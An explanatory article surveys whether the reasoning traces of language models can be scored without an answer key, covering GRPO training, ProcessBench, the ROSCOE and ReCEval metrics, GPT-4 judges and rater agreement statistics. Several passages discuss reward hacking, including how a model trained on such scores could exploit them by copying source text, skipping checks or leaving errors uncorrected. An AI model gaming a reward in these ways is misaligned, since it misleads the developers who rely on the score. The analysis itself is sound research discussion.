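# Can reasoning quality be rewarded without knowing the correct answer?

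## What it means to score reasoning without an answer key

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually write out some working before they answer a hard question. This working, called the reasoning trace, can include calculations, guesses, checks and abandoned attempts. Developers have made models much better at reasoning by giving them problems with a known correct answer (an answer key) and rewarding them when their final answer matches it. This answer-based reward does not depend on the content of the trace.

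Many of the questions people ask models have no answer key, so researchers have looked for a quality score, a number meant to rate a reasoning trace separately from whether its answer is correct. Most proposals use task-agnostic criteria, which aren't specific to any subject, such as whether the steps are coherent and whether the text repeats itself or strays from the question. Whether such a score can replace or supplement an answer key depends on what it measures and on what a model learns to do when trained to raise it.

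### Training on answers

When a maths problem has a known answer, the model writes several traces for it, which differ because the model picks each word partly at random. A small program extracts the final answer from each trace and compares it with the key. For a programming task, the program runs the code against test cases instead. Traces with the right answer earn 1 and the rest earn 0. A training step then adjusts the model's parameters to make the higher-scoring traces more probable and the lower-scoring ones less so, and the cycle repeats with new problems.

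The best-known demonstration is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct final answers and the use of markers that separate reasoning from answer, "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself". It chose this approach because it suspected that human ideas of good reasoning would hold the model back. Any proposal to reward the reasoning itself has to account for how well R1-Zero did without such a reward. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

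DeepSeek's training rule, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), comes from the company's earlier paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods trained a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the average of the group instead. Each trace gets an "advantage":

advantage = (reward of this trace − mean reward of its group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

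Training makes traces with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. R1-Zero was trained on groups of 16 traces per question. If all 16 earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. An answer-based reward also gives every word in a trace the same advantage, so if a trace contains a mistake but still reaches the correct answer, training can reinforce the mistake too.

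A score has two other common uses. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N traces and the user keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the model. In early versions, described in the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), researchers trained a separate scorer on maths problems and kept the top-ranked solution. The other use is training on preference pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to train a model directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, without reinforcement learning. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) applied this to reasoning, using pairs in which the preferred trace ends in the correct answer and the rejected trace ends in a wrong one. The retrained model then writes the traces for the next round.

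All of these procedures need only a way to rank traces, and the mathematics is the same whatever produces the ranking. Replacing the answer check with a quality score is therefore easy to program, but it is hard to know whether the score is as trustworthy as the check.

### Why people want more than an answer check

Answer checks fail for the vast majority of real-world tasks, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), because no program can verify that the response is correct. Examples include a legal memo or advice on whether to take a job. The usual substitute is a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's text. DeepSeek used reward models for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage, because longer training on them risked reward hacking, in which the model raises the score without improving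 what the score was meant to measure. *DeepSeek-R1* leaves the lack of a dependable reward for tasks such as writing as an open problem.

The other complaint applies even where an answer key exists. A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning and still receive the full reward if only the answer is scored.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how often solutions with correct final answers contain faulty reasoning. The team collected 3,400 step-by-step maths solutions from twelve open models and had experts with doctoral-level training mark the earliest error in each. They discarded a solution if no three of five experts could agree, which removed about 30% of the material. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share with at least one faulty step was 3.5% for grade-school problems (the GSM8K dataset), 18.8% for the harder MATH dataset, and 32.2% and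 51.8% for two olympiad-level sets. An answer check would have rewarded all of these flawed solutions.

The 51.8% figure is dated, since it comes from Qwen and Llama models of 2024, and it counts any error, however harmless. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined 237 physics solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with a correct answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step, but the argument for the answer failed in only two of those. The other errors were in side remarks or in branches that the model abandoned or repaired, or were too small to change the result. Physics questions and olympiad problems are too different to infer a trend from the two percentages, but the breakdown is a good reason not to read the older figure as meaning that half of all correct answers are luck.

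Some correct answers reached through wrong reasoning are luck, or close to it. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted such cases from a small answer-trained model into six types. One is numerical coincidence, such as simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes. Another is "miracle steps", which are jumps from a muddled derivation straight to the correct result. When the model had to answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the miracle-step problems, against 63% for the other types. Memorized answers are a plausible explanation. Whatever the cause, rewarding only the answer reinforces the faulty reasoning.

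It is less clear how much damage this does over a whole training run. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), a model was trained to reason about images with a reward based only on its answers. The share of traces whose reasoning did not match the model's own answer rose from 6% at training step 60 to 19% at step 140. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a second model could recover the answer from the trace without seeing the question. After answer-based training, the traces were worse by this measure on 17 of 40 tasks, and they reliably improved only on tasks where accuracy had risen by more than 50 points. Perhaps the model did not need its reasoning on the other tasks, since training it to answer directly worked about as well where the traces ended up uninformative.

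### Four criteria, one of which needs the key

Scoring reasoning on more than its final answer requires deciding what else counts as good. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) surveyed the criteria in use, found the terminology inconsistent, and sorted the terms into four groups.

A reasoning step is grounded if it is faithful to the question and the material supplied with it. If a supplied document gives 1955 as the year Einstein died and a step gives 1965, the step is ungrounded.

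A reasoning step is valid if it follows from earlier steps without error. In mathematics, this means correct calculation and deduction. Work on factual and common-sense questions sometimes uses a far weaker standard, under which a step only has to avoid contradicting earlier ones.

A step is coherent if the trace has already established everything the step relies on. A line that adds 42 to 16 is incoherent if the 42 appears without explanation. The number may still be right, so a step can be valid but incoherent. Coherence is the most subjective of the four criteria, because writers often skip obvious steps and people disagree about what is obvious. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a truism that one dataset's annotators marked as a necessary step and another's marked as unnecessary.

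Utility is whether a step helps to reach the correct answer. Researchers measure it by comparing the step with a known solution, or by letting a model continue from that step many times and counting how often it ends up right. Both methods need an answer key, so nobody can compute utility for a question without one. The other three criteria don't need a key, because they only compare a step with the question or with the rest of the trace.

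Two more criteria come up constantly in proposals for quality scores. Redundancy is text that could be removed without affecting the rest of the reasoning, and focus is whether the reasoning addresses the question the user asked. Lee and Hockenmaier place redundancy and irrelevance close to utility, since both concern what a step contributes. Even so, a reader can spot a repeated calculation or a digression without knowing the answer, so for the purpose of scoring without a key they belong with groundedness, validity and coherence. (Faithfulness, whether the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer, is a separate matter, and Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, treat it as a target of its own alongside validity.)

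Many step-by-step scorers are trained on labels that record how often a step led to the correct answer. Such a scorer measures utility, even when its makers present it as a measure of sound reasoning, and it depends on an answer key through its training data. In results that Lee and Hockenmaier compare, scorers trained on utility labels were clearly worse at finding invalid steps than scorers trained from the same base model on validity labels.

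Long traces are also hard to score because current models try things, find mistakes and back up. Most existing metrics give the mistaken steps low marks for validity and utility, so a trace can lose points for errors that the model went on to correct.

### Three traces for one problem

A small example shows how the criteria can give different results. Maya buys 3 boxes of 8 pencils and gives 5 pencils to each of her 2 brothers. How many pencils does she have left? The answer is 14.

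- The sound trace: "3 × 8 = 24 pencils bought. 2 × 5 = 10 given away. 24 − 10 = 14."
- The misread trace: "3 × 8 = 24 pencils bought. 5 given away. 24 − 5 = 19."
- The lucky trace: "3 × 8 = 26 pencils bought. 2 × 5 = 12 given away. 26 − 12 = 14."

| | Sound | Misread | Lucky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | pass | fail | pass |
| Validity | pass | pass | fail |
| Coherence | pass | pass | pass |
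| No redundancy | pass | pass | pass |
| Focus | pass | pass | pass |
| Utility | pass | fail | depends on the method |
| Answer matches key | yes | no | yes |

In the misread trace, each calculation is correct and every number has a source, but the question says 5 pencils *each*. This error shows up only in groundedness. The lucky trace takes the right numbers from the question but gets two multiplications wrong by the same amount, so the errors cancel. Its utility depends on how it is measured. Most continuations from "3 × 8 = 26" would end at the wrong answer, 16, which makes the step harmful. A cruder method that labels whole traces by their final answer gives the step full credit.

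If GRPO treats the three traces as one group, an answer-based reward of 1, 0 and 1 gives advantages of +0.71 for the sound trace, −1.41 for the misread one and +0.71 for the lucky one. Training then reinforces the lucky trace's bad multiplication as strongly as the sound trace's correct multiplication. If the reward is instead the number of the five key-free criteria that a trace passes, the rewards are 5, 4 and 4 and the advantages are +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, so training reinforces only the sound trace.

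The quality score's apparent advantage here assumes a perfect grader. The grader is usually a judge model, a language model prompted to grade another model's text. If it checks the arithmetic but overlooks the word "each" in the question, the counts become 5, 5 and 4, and training pushes the model towards 19 as strongly as towards 14.

In a self-contained problem like this one, if every step of a trace is grounded and valid and the last step answers the question, the answer has to be correct. A perfect check of groundedness and validity would therefore check the answer without a key. But it would also take about as much skill as solving the problem, and that skill is scarce on hard problems. Coherence, redundancy and focus are easier to judge, but all three traces in this example pass on each of them.

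Even the criteria that are easy to apply can penalize harmless omissions and useful checks. Without "2 × 5 = 10 given away", the sound trace loses coherence, though most readers would not mind the gap. If it calculates 3 × 8 a second time as a check, it counts as redundant, yet the same check might have exposed the error in the lucky trace.

### Three tests for a quality score

A proposed score can face three kinds of test, and researchers often report only the easier ones.

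The oldest way to test a reasoning score is to check whether it ranks a batch of traces much as human raters do. The test is only as reliable as the raters' agreement with each other, so careful researchers report a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a physics solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which erroneous step came first. They also rated coherence, but 92% of those ratings were the same value. The team dropped the question because a rating that hardly varies cannot separate good traces from bad ones.

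Whether a score predicts correct answers is a more objective test. Researchers take problems that have a key, hide it from the scorer, and see whether high-scoring traces tend to be right, usually by best-of-N selection. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares scores on 512 grade-school problems with 32 sampled traces each. A perfect checker picked a correct trace for 77.2% of the problems, which were all the problems that had one. Flipping 10% of the checker's verdicts cut this to 53.1%. A score for correct formatting alone reached 21.3%, no better than picking at random.

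This test is biased because it measures utility, so it penalizes a score that rightly marks down a trace that reached the right answer by luck. The test also fails if the scorer sees the answer key. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven judge models solutions with wrong answers and labelled those answers as correct. The judges flagged a share of the faulty solutions that was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. They had been checking the conclusion at least as much as the argument.

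The hardest test of a score is to use it as a training reward and see whether the reasoning improves as the score rises. A score can pass both other tests and fail this one, because human raters and selection experiments normally work with traces written before anyone optimized the score. Best-of-32 searches 32 traces per question, whereas R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 traces each, more than five million in all. A search on that scale is likely to find any weakness in the score. Training may also change the reasoning a model writes down without changing how it actually reasons. A fair test therefore needs a measure that played no part in the reward, such as a hidden answer key or human readers who do not know which model wrote which trace.

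## ROSCOE: early automatic scores compared with human ratings

Researchers compared automatic scores with human ratings well before current reasoning models existed. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2022) introduced 18 scores for step-by-step reasoning, the first broad suite of its kind, and tested them against expert ratings of almost a thousand traces. The traces came from GPT-3 and were mostly a few sentences long, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, though later scores have had many of the same problems.

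Eleven of the 18 scores are "reference-free", meaning they need only the question and the trace. The other seven also need a reference, a known good solution to compare the trace with.

### Four families of scores

Every ROSCOE score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The semantic alignment family matches each step with the most similar sentence in the question, as a rough check of groundedness. The semantic similarity family compares whole traces with the question, and steps with each other. The logical inference family checks for contradictions. The language coherence family measures how grammatical the text is and how predictable it is to GPT-2, an older language model. This sense of "coherence" is much looser than the one in the previous section, since a fluent trace can still skip a step it relies on.

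The first two families rely on embeddings. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, which works as a direction in space, and texts with similar meanings get similar directions. The cosine similarity of two texts is 1 if their directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. ROSCOE's score for repetition between steps is:

repetition score = (1 − highest cosine similarity between any two steps) ÷ 2

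The sound trace from the pencil problem has three steps: "3 × 8 = 24 pencils bought. 2 × 5 = 10 given away. 24 − 10 = 14." In this example, the invented similarities are 0.6 between the first and second steps, 0.5 between the first and third, and 0.4 between the second and third. The highest is 0.6, so the score is (1 − 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.2.

An added fourth step could be an idle repeat, such as "So 3 × 8 = 24 pencils bought", or a legitimate recheck, such as "Check: 3 × 8 = 24 pencils bought". Both are nearly identical to the first step, and if the similarity is 0.96 in each case, both traces score 0.02. The recheck would score about the same in the lucky trace, where the first step says 26 and the check exposes the mistake, because only one number differs between the two sentences.

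Traces without a recheck can also be scored as repetitive. GPT-3 correctly solved a GSM8K problem about how many potted plants Mary has left after buying some and giving some away. Its four steps used similar wording ("for a total of 80", "for a total of 98"), and the trace scored 0.001, about as low as traces with real repetition.

The formula uses the highest similarity between any two steps, so adding steps can lower the score but never raise it. Three steps make 3 pairs, while a hundred make 4,950, and a single close match among them is enough to give the whole trace a low score.

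The self-contradiction score has the same structure but uses an entailment model, which reads two sentences and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither:

self-consistency score = 1 − highest probability of contradiction between any two steps

If one step is "All the graphite is inside the reactor" and another is "Some of the graphite is outside the reactor," the model might assign a probability of 0.95 to contradiction, for a score of 0.05. But the lucky trace can score well on this measure, since "3 × 8 = 26" is false without contradicting any other step. A trace that includes a correction from 26 to 24 would probably score lower than one with the mistake left uncorrected.

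### The ratings and Somers' D

The human ratings cover one trace for each of 965 questions: 210 from DROP (reading comprehension with counting or arithmetic), 200 from GSM8K, 151 from e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), and 195 from COSMOS-QA and 209 from SemEval (both requiring common sense about everyday stories). Five experts did the rating, because Golovneva and colleagues had struggled to get accurate work from anonymous crowd workers even at $30 an hour. The experts rated each trace's overall quality from 1 ("incomprehensible and wrong") to 5 ("clear and correct") and marked specific errors, such as missing steps, redundancy and bad arithmetic.

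To compare a score with an error label, the team used a statistic called Somers' D. Take every possible pair of traces in which one has the error and the other doesn't, and count how often the trace without the error gets the higher score:

D = (pairs ranked correctly − pairs ranked wrongly) ÷ all pairs

A pair with tied scores counts as neither correct nor incorrect. D is 1 if the score ranks every pair correctly, 0 if it does no better than chance and −1 if it ranks every pair backwards. For the five-point quality rating, D uses every pair of traces that received different ratings.

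The main results for the reference-free scores are below, along with two older scores for generated text, BERTScore and BARTScore.

| | DROP | GSM8K | e-SNLI | COSMOS-QA | SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE semantic alignment | 0.578 | 0.392 | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.337 |
| ROSCOE semantic similarity (ROSCOE-SS) | 0.824 | 0.514 | 0.530 | 0.593 | 0.411 |
| ROSCOE logical inference | 0.584 | 0.345 | 0.531 | 0.444 | 0.372 |
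| ROSCOE language coherence | 0.205 | −0.184 | 0.447 | −0.212 | 0.517 |
| BARTScore | −0.835 | −0.546 | 0.549 | −0.544 | none significant |
| BERTScore | 0.275 | 0.235 | 0.590 | −0.420 | −0.295 |

ROSCOE-SS looks impressive at 0.824 on DROP. With no ties, that would mean ranking about 91% of the pairs correctly.

However, each figure is the highest across error types, and for the ROSCOE families also across the scores in the family. Both 0.824 on DROP and 0.514 on GSM8K come from comparing the repetition score with the redundancy label, which applied to only 25 of the 210 DROP traces and 13 of the 200 GSM8K traces. Against overall quality, the same score reaches 0.036 on DROP and 0.199 on GSM8K. The most common fault in the DROP traces was a missing step, which the experts found in 109 of them. The repetition score does not detect missing steps (−0.016), and the best of ROSCOE's reference-free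 scores reaches only 0.205.

The headline number shows that a repetition detector can detect redundancy. This is useful to know, but detecting redundancy falls far short of measuring reasoning quality.

BARTScore estimates how probable one text is given another, here the trace given the question. Its −0.835 on DROP, also for redundancy, means that it scored the redundant trace higher in about 92% of pairs. The likely reason is copying, since a copied passage is very probable given the original. In one example, GPT-3 answered a question about Peter the Great's Azov campaign by reproducing most of the passage.

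All eleven of the older scores tested have this problem on DROP, with values for redundancy between −0.62 and −0.84. Most of them still appear in the results with a positive number because they did better on another error. For example, BERTScore's 0.275 is for factual errors, and its value for redundancy is −0.647. ROSCOE's own alignment scores are also negative on redundancy, and the copied Azov passage received 0.966 out of 1 on one of them. Adding the suite's scores into a single number would therefore combine scores that move in opposite directions.

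In principle, a strong negative correlation is as informative as a positive one. With its sign flipped, BARTScore detects redundant DROP traces about as well as ROSCOE does. But choosing the sign requires human ratings, and the right sign can differ between datasets. For missing steps, BARTScore's correlation is 0.549 on e-SNLI and slightly below zero on DROP.

### Where correct solutions enter

The scores are reference-free when used, but building them required correct solutions. Golovneva and colleagues trained their embedding model on correct solutions from several datasets and on copies they had deliberately damaged, for example by negating a step or changing a number. The model learned to place a correct solution closer to its question than a damaged one.

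This helped enormously on damage of the same kind. One score measures the similarity between the whole trace and the question. On competition maths solutions, its Somers' D for spotting a randomly changed number rose from 0.078 with an off-the-shelf embedding model to 0.698 with the specially trained one. On GPT-3's real traces for GSM8K, the specially trained version reached only 0.097 against overall quality. The two tests use different problems, so the comparison isn't clean, but the gap is large enough to make artificial errors look like a poor substitute for real ones. (The repetition score barely depends on this training. On GSM8K it did better with an off-the-shelf model, at 0.638.)

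### Information gain and GPT-4 as a judge

A repeated sentence is easy to detect, but what matters more is whether a step adds anything. Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, tried to measure this directly. They trained small language models to predict a trace's final answer from its steps, and scored each step by how much easier it made the prediction:

information gain of a step = log P(answer, given the steps so far and this one) − log P(answer, given only the steps so far)

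If a step raises the probability of the answer from 0.2 to 0.8, its gain is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A step that only repeats earlier content leaves the probability unchanged, so its gain is zero. The whole trace gets the score of its least informative step. ReCEval also scores correctness separately, using entailment models to check whether a step's conclusion follows from its premises and whether it contradicts anything earlier.

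The "answer" in this formula is whatever the trace concludes, so scoring a trace doesn't require an answer key. But this also means a trace can be highly informative about a wrong answer. In the misread pencil trace, "24 − 5 = 19" makes 19 very easy to predict. A careful recheck still scores like a needless repeat, because confirming a result that was already right adds almost nothing to the prediction.

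ReCEval beat ROSCOE on five of six error types in artificially damaged solutions, all except verbatim repetition. Prasad and colleagues report only small gains in agreement with human ratings of overall quality, from 0.28 to 0.36 on GSM8K and from 0.19 to 0.22 on DROP. The DROP gain is doubtful because their comparison left out ROSCOE's language coherence scores. One of these, the grammar checker, matched human ratings of overall quality on DROP better than any other ROSCOE score in ROSCOE's own results, at 0.220.

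Prasad and colleagues also report that selecting high-scoring traces improved performance on the tasks themselves.

The larger improvement came from dropping purpose-built formulas. *SOCREVAL* (He, Zhang and Roth, 2023) asked GPT-4 to rate each trace from 1 to 5, using the same wording that ROSCOE's experts had seen. It then improved the prompt with three instructions loosely inspired by the Socratic method: consider both the explanation and the answer, write an analysis before rating, and solve the problem yourself first. The tests covered four of the five ROSCOE datasets (200 GSM8K examples, 151 from e-SNLI, 210 from DROP and 195 from COSMOS-QA) and used Somers' D to measure agreement with human ratings of overall quality.

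| | GSM8K | e-SNLI | DROP | COSMOS-QA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reference-free ROSCOE score | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, SocREval prompt | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

On GSM8K, ROSCOE's best score rises from 0.32 to 0.81 when it can compare the trace with a correct solution. SocREval reaches 0.82 without one, but much of its improvement comes from telling GPT-4 to solve the problem first, which by itself raises the score from 0.57 to 0.74. GPT-4 is then, in effect, comparing the trace with its own solution. This works well on grade-school maths, which GPT-4 can mostly solve, but it gives no reason to expect the same result on problems that are too hard for the judge.

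The human ratings also depend on whether the answer is correct. A 5 means "clear and correct", and He and colleagues found that the experts gave clearly lower ratings to GSM8K traces with wrong answers. GPT-4 overrated those traces with the plain prompt, and the SocREval prompt reduced the overrating. So part of SocREval's improvement comes from detecting wrong answers better, which is useful but doesn't measure reasoning quality apart from the answer.

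GPT-4 was also grading a weaker model. He and colleagues left open whether it could judge its own reasoning equally well.

### From rating old traces to training new ones

Process reward models and prompted judges have largely replaced these early scores. A process reward model is a language model with a small extra output layer, trained on labelled examples to score each step. Prompted judges, as in SocREval, are now a standard way to score several criteria at once. Lee and Hockenmaier compare published results on common-sense questions, where an off-the-shelf entailment model was good at checking groundedness but more than 10 percentage points behind judge models at checking validity. Repetition measures are now used mainly alongside other measures, including in some training rewards.

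Golovneva and colleagues left using their scores to improve models to future work, and their correlations are weak evidence that this would go well. One reason is that they had a single trace per question, so they only compared traces for different questions. Best-of-N selection and GRPO need to rank several traces for the *same* question. A score could correlate with human ratings just by detecting which questions tend to produce bad traces, such as those with long passages that are easy to copy, without helping to choose between two attempts at one question.

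ROSCOE's scores shift between datasets, so a cutoff that separates repetitive from normal traces on one dataset would flag almost every trace on another. A fixed quality threshold would therefore not work, but the shift matters less for GRPO, which only compares traces within a group.

The bigger worry is that a model trained on these scores could learn to exploit them. It could raise ROSCOE's alignment scores by copying the passage. GPT-3 did this without being rewarded for it, and the copy scored 0.966. The model could most easily raise the repetition score by writing fewer steps and never checking them, and the self-consistency score by leaving mistakes uncorrected. Correlations with ratings of GPT-3's traces would not show any of this.

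## How far people agree on what good reasoning is

Researchers tested ROSCOE and its successors by comparing the metrics' scores with human ratings. This comparison works only if people rate the same reasoning similarly, and if their ratings reflect the reasoning rather than something else about the text.

An intelligence analyst's forecast can take years to come true or fail, so anyone checking the quality of the report before then has to grade its reasoning. US intelligence agencies have written rules for this, and outside researchers have tested how consistently people apply them.

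### Grading intelligence reports

In 2004 the US Congress ordered reforms of the intelligence agencies, after they failed to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 and misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes. One result was Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets nine "analytic tradecraft standards". For example, a report should describe the quality of its sources, express uncertainty properly, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, and argue clearly and logically. These criteria are task-agnostic, though they were written for human authors years before anyone needed them for language models.

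According to van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, two official raters score a report on each standard from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) and agree on a joint result, which a third rater checks. The accuracy standard instead has the levels "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", which a rater can presumably assign without waiting to see whether the judgement was right.

According to National Intelligence University (2024), some critics find the standards too basic to contribute much to good analysis, but supporters and many critics consider them better than what came before.

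In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested whether different raters would give the same report the same score. The 15 raters had postgraduate training in the humanities and experience marking essays. After two hours of training on the official scale, each worked alone through the same 64 reports over four days. The reports answered four invented intelligence problems that included all the information needed to solve them. The team left out one standard that didn't apply and added up the scores on the other eight.

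Their measure of reliability was the intraclass correlation, which is roughly:

reliability = variation between reports ÷ (variation between reports + disagreement between raters on the same report)

The measure of agreement is 1 if the raters always give a report the same score, and 0 if their scores don't depend on which report they read. For a single rater it was 0.366, which is poor by the usual benchmarks. A little over a third of the variation in scores came from differences between the reports, and the rest came from the raters.

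Averaging several raters helps because their individual errors partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in test theory, predicts how much it helps, where r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For three raters, this gives 3 × 0.366 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.366) = 0.63. The measured values are close to the predictions:

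| Raters averaged | Measured reliability | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | – |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With three raters, reliability is just high enough to count as good by the benchmarks, though the margin of error is wide (0.42 to 0.80). Marcoci and colleagues recommend using at least three raters and advise extreme caution about any evaluation by one person.

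Dropping one of the eight criteria improved reliability about as much as adding three more raters. The criterion was whether the report made effective use of charts and other visual material, and the raters had little idea how to apply it to these reports. Without it, the reliability of three raters rose from 0.61 to 0.76. The same problem can affect any quality score that adds up criteria, because a criterion that people can't apply consistently mostly adds noise to the total.

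The raters weren't intelligence analysts, and it's unclear whether professional raters would agree with each other more or less. Professionals have more experience and discuss their scores, but real reports are harder to assess than answers to self-contained puzzles.

Training seems to help, but the evidence is thin. In a companion study, *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* by Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, postgraduates who had only read through the scale rated 27 reports. The average of three raters' scores had a reliability of 0.29. A new group spent 45 minutes agreeing on grades for a practice report, then rated some of the reports that had caused the most disagreement. Reliability rose to 0.61, but that figure comes from ten reports, and its 95% interval runs from below zero to 0.89. Agreement did not improve on some of the most important criteria, including the use of clear logic and argument,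 and the training made almost no difference for a rater working alone.

### Agreement by chance

Studies of AI reasoning traces usually report how often two raters gave the same label. This raw agreement is easy to understand, but two people who labelled traces at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

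Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each rater uses each label, so when nearly all the labels are the same, kappa can be low even if the raters almost always agree.

Suppose that two raters each read 100 traces and mark them as valid or invalid. They both accept 94, and each rejects a different 3:

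| | Rater B: valid | Rater B: invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: valid | 94 | 3 |
| Rater A: invalid | 3 | 0 |

The raters agree on 94% of the traces. But each rater labels 97% of them "valid", so two people labeling at random at that rate would agree on 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 94.18% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.9418) ÷ (1 − 0.9418), or about −0.03.

If the raters had each rejected half of the traces and still agreed on 94, the expected agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.88. Changing a few labels can also change kappa a lot when nearly all the labels are the same, as they are here. If the raters had both rejected the same two traces and each rejected one other that the other rater accepted, raw agreement would rise from 94% to 98% and kappa from −0.03 to 0.66.

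### Choosing the better of two traces

*Long Listening Thoughts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training set for teaching models to reason about sounds. Twelve graduate students compared the reasoning traces in a sample of 96 pairs, with two students judging each pair. In half of the pairs, one trace was a short piece of reasoning that reached the correct answer, and the other was the same reasoning plus a continuation that went back over it and reached the same answer. The students had to choose which trace was better overall, "considering audio grounding, detail, and reasoning quality", and ties weren't allowed.

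The two students agreed on 50% of these pairs, for a kappa of −0.09. They favored the longer trace, which got 65% of the votes. But two people who picked the longer trace 65% of the time without reading anything would agree on about 54.5% of the pairs (0.65² + 0.35²), slightly more than the students did.

The sample is small. The question applied to at most 48 pairs, and the students set some of those aside because the audio didn't support the question. With about 40 pairs, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%. But even 65% would mean a kappa of only about 0.23, so agreement is low across the whole range.

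This disagreement is especially awkward because an answer check would give both traces in each of these pairs the same reward. One of the main reasons to add a quality score is to choose between traces with correct answers, and here the raters couldn't agree on the choice. But one trace in each pair contains the other plus some extra checking, and reasonable people can differ about whether that checking is careful or redundant.

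More specific questions didn't always work better. One, a check of groundedness, was whether the trace mentioned sounds that weren't in the clip. The students agreed on 79% of traces (kappa 0.21), but at least one of them flagged a problem in 26% of traces and both did in only 5%. When one student flagged a trace, the other usually disagreed.

### Why near-perfect ratings can't validate a score

The students also judged whether each trace's reasoning was logically coherent and plausible, step by step. They agreed 94% of the time, with a kappa of −0.03, the same figures as in the worked example. Kim and colleagues attribute the low kappa to skewed labels and rely on raw agreement instead.

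A kappa of −0.03 doesn't mean the student raters disagreed about most traces. However, the 94% doesn't show that they can recognize bad reasoning, because they considered hardly any of the reasoning bad. A judge model had already discarded traces with invalid reasoning. This makes sense for a training set, and the students' job was to check that the filter had worked, but it means we can learn very little about the raters from their ratings.

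Ratings like these can't show whether a quality score works. In the worked example, a score that called every trace valid would match each rater on 97 of 100 traces, which is better than the raters match each other. Somers' D wouldn't reward such a score, because it only compares traces with different labels. But the result then depends on three traces that one rater rejected and the other accepted. A score that ranked rater A's three rejected traces at the bottom would look perfect against rater A but worse than chance against rater B, whose three rejected traces would be among the rest.

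The physics annotators in Yeadon and colleagues' pilot had the same problem with coherence. The only real remedy is to include many bad traces. The GPT-3 traces behind the ROSCOE ratings had many errors, so in this respect they were a better test than polished modern traces would be.

### Narrower criteria

Perhaps "better reasoning" is too vague a thing to ask about, and people would agree more if they rated specific qualities. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAMIND*, did this for reasoning about mental health, such as identifying the thinking error in someone's description of their day. Two trained evaluators independently rated 100 traces from 0 to 2 on four criteria. One of the evaluators, a counsellor with 14 years of certification, had written the guidelines. Raw agreement was:

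- 92% on whether the trace avoids unnecessary clinical terms
- 83% on whether every step is necessary
- 85% on logical coherence
- 86% on whether the steps add information

These agreement rates are much better than 50%, but they aren't corrected for chance. It's also unclear how much of the 90% expert agreement on labels for the Thinking Reward Model, another scorer of reasoning traces, is due to chance. Xiao and colleagues report kappa, which corrects for chance, for a different comparison, between their judge model and labels that the two humans had agreed on for an earlier set of 70 traces. On adding information, the judge's raw agreement was also 86%, but kappa was only 0.48. If the humans' labels were about as unevenly split, their own 86% agreement would correspond to a similar kappa. By this rough method, kappa between the two humans would be about 0.82 for clinical terms and 0.72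 for necessary steps, which is good.

The results for logical coherence are harder to interpret. The judge matched the humans' negotiated label on all 70 traces in the earlier set, yet the humans disagreed with each other on 15 of the 100 traces in the larger set. The judge's perfect match is odd given that disagreement, unless the earlier set was unusually clear-cut.

In one case, the two evaluators disagreed over a fine distinction. A writer had played well at football but described it as a "terrible game", and the trace repeated that the game was bad. Both evaluators accepted the trace's conclusion about the thinking error. One took a point off for coherence because the trace seemed to treat the writer's opinion as a fact, while the other read the phrase as a report of how the writer felt.

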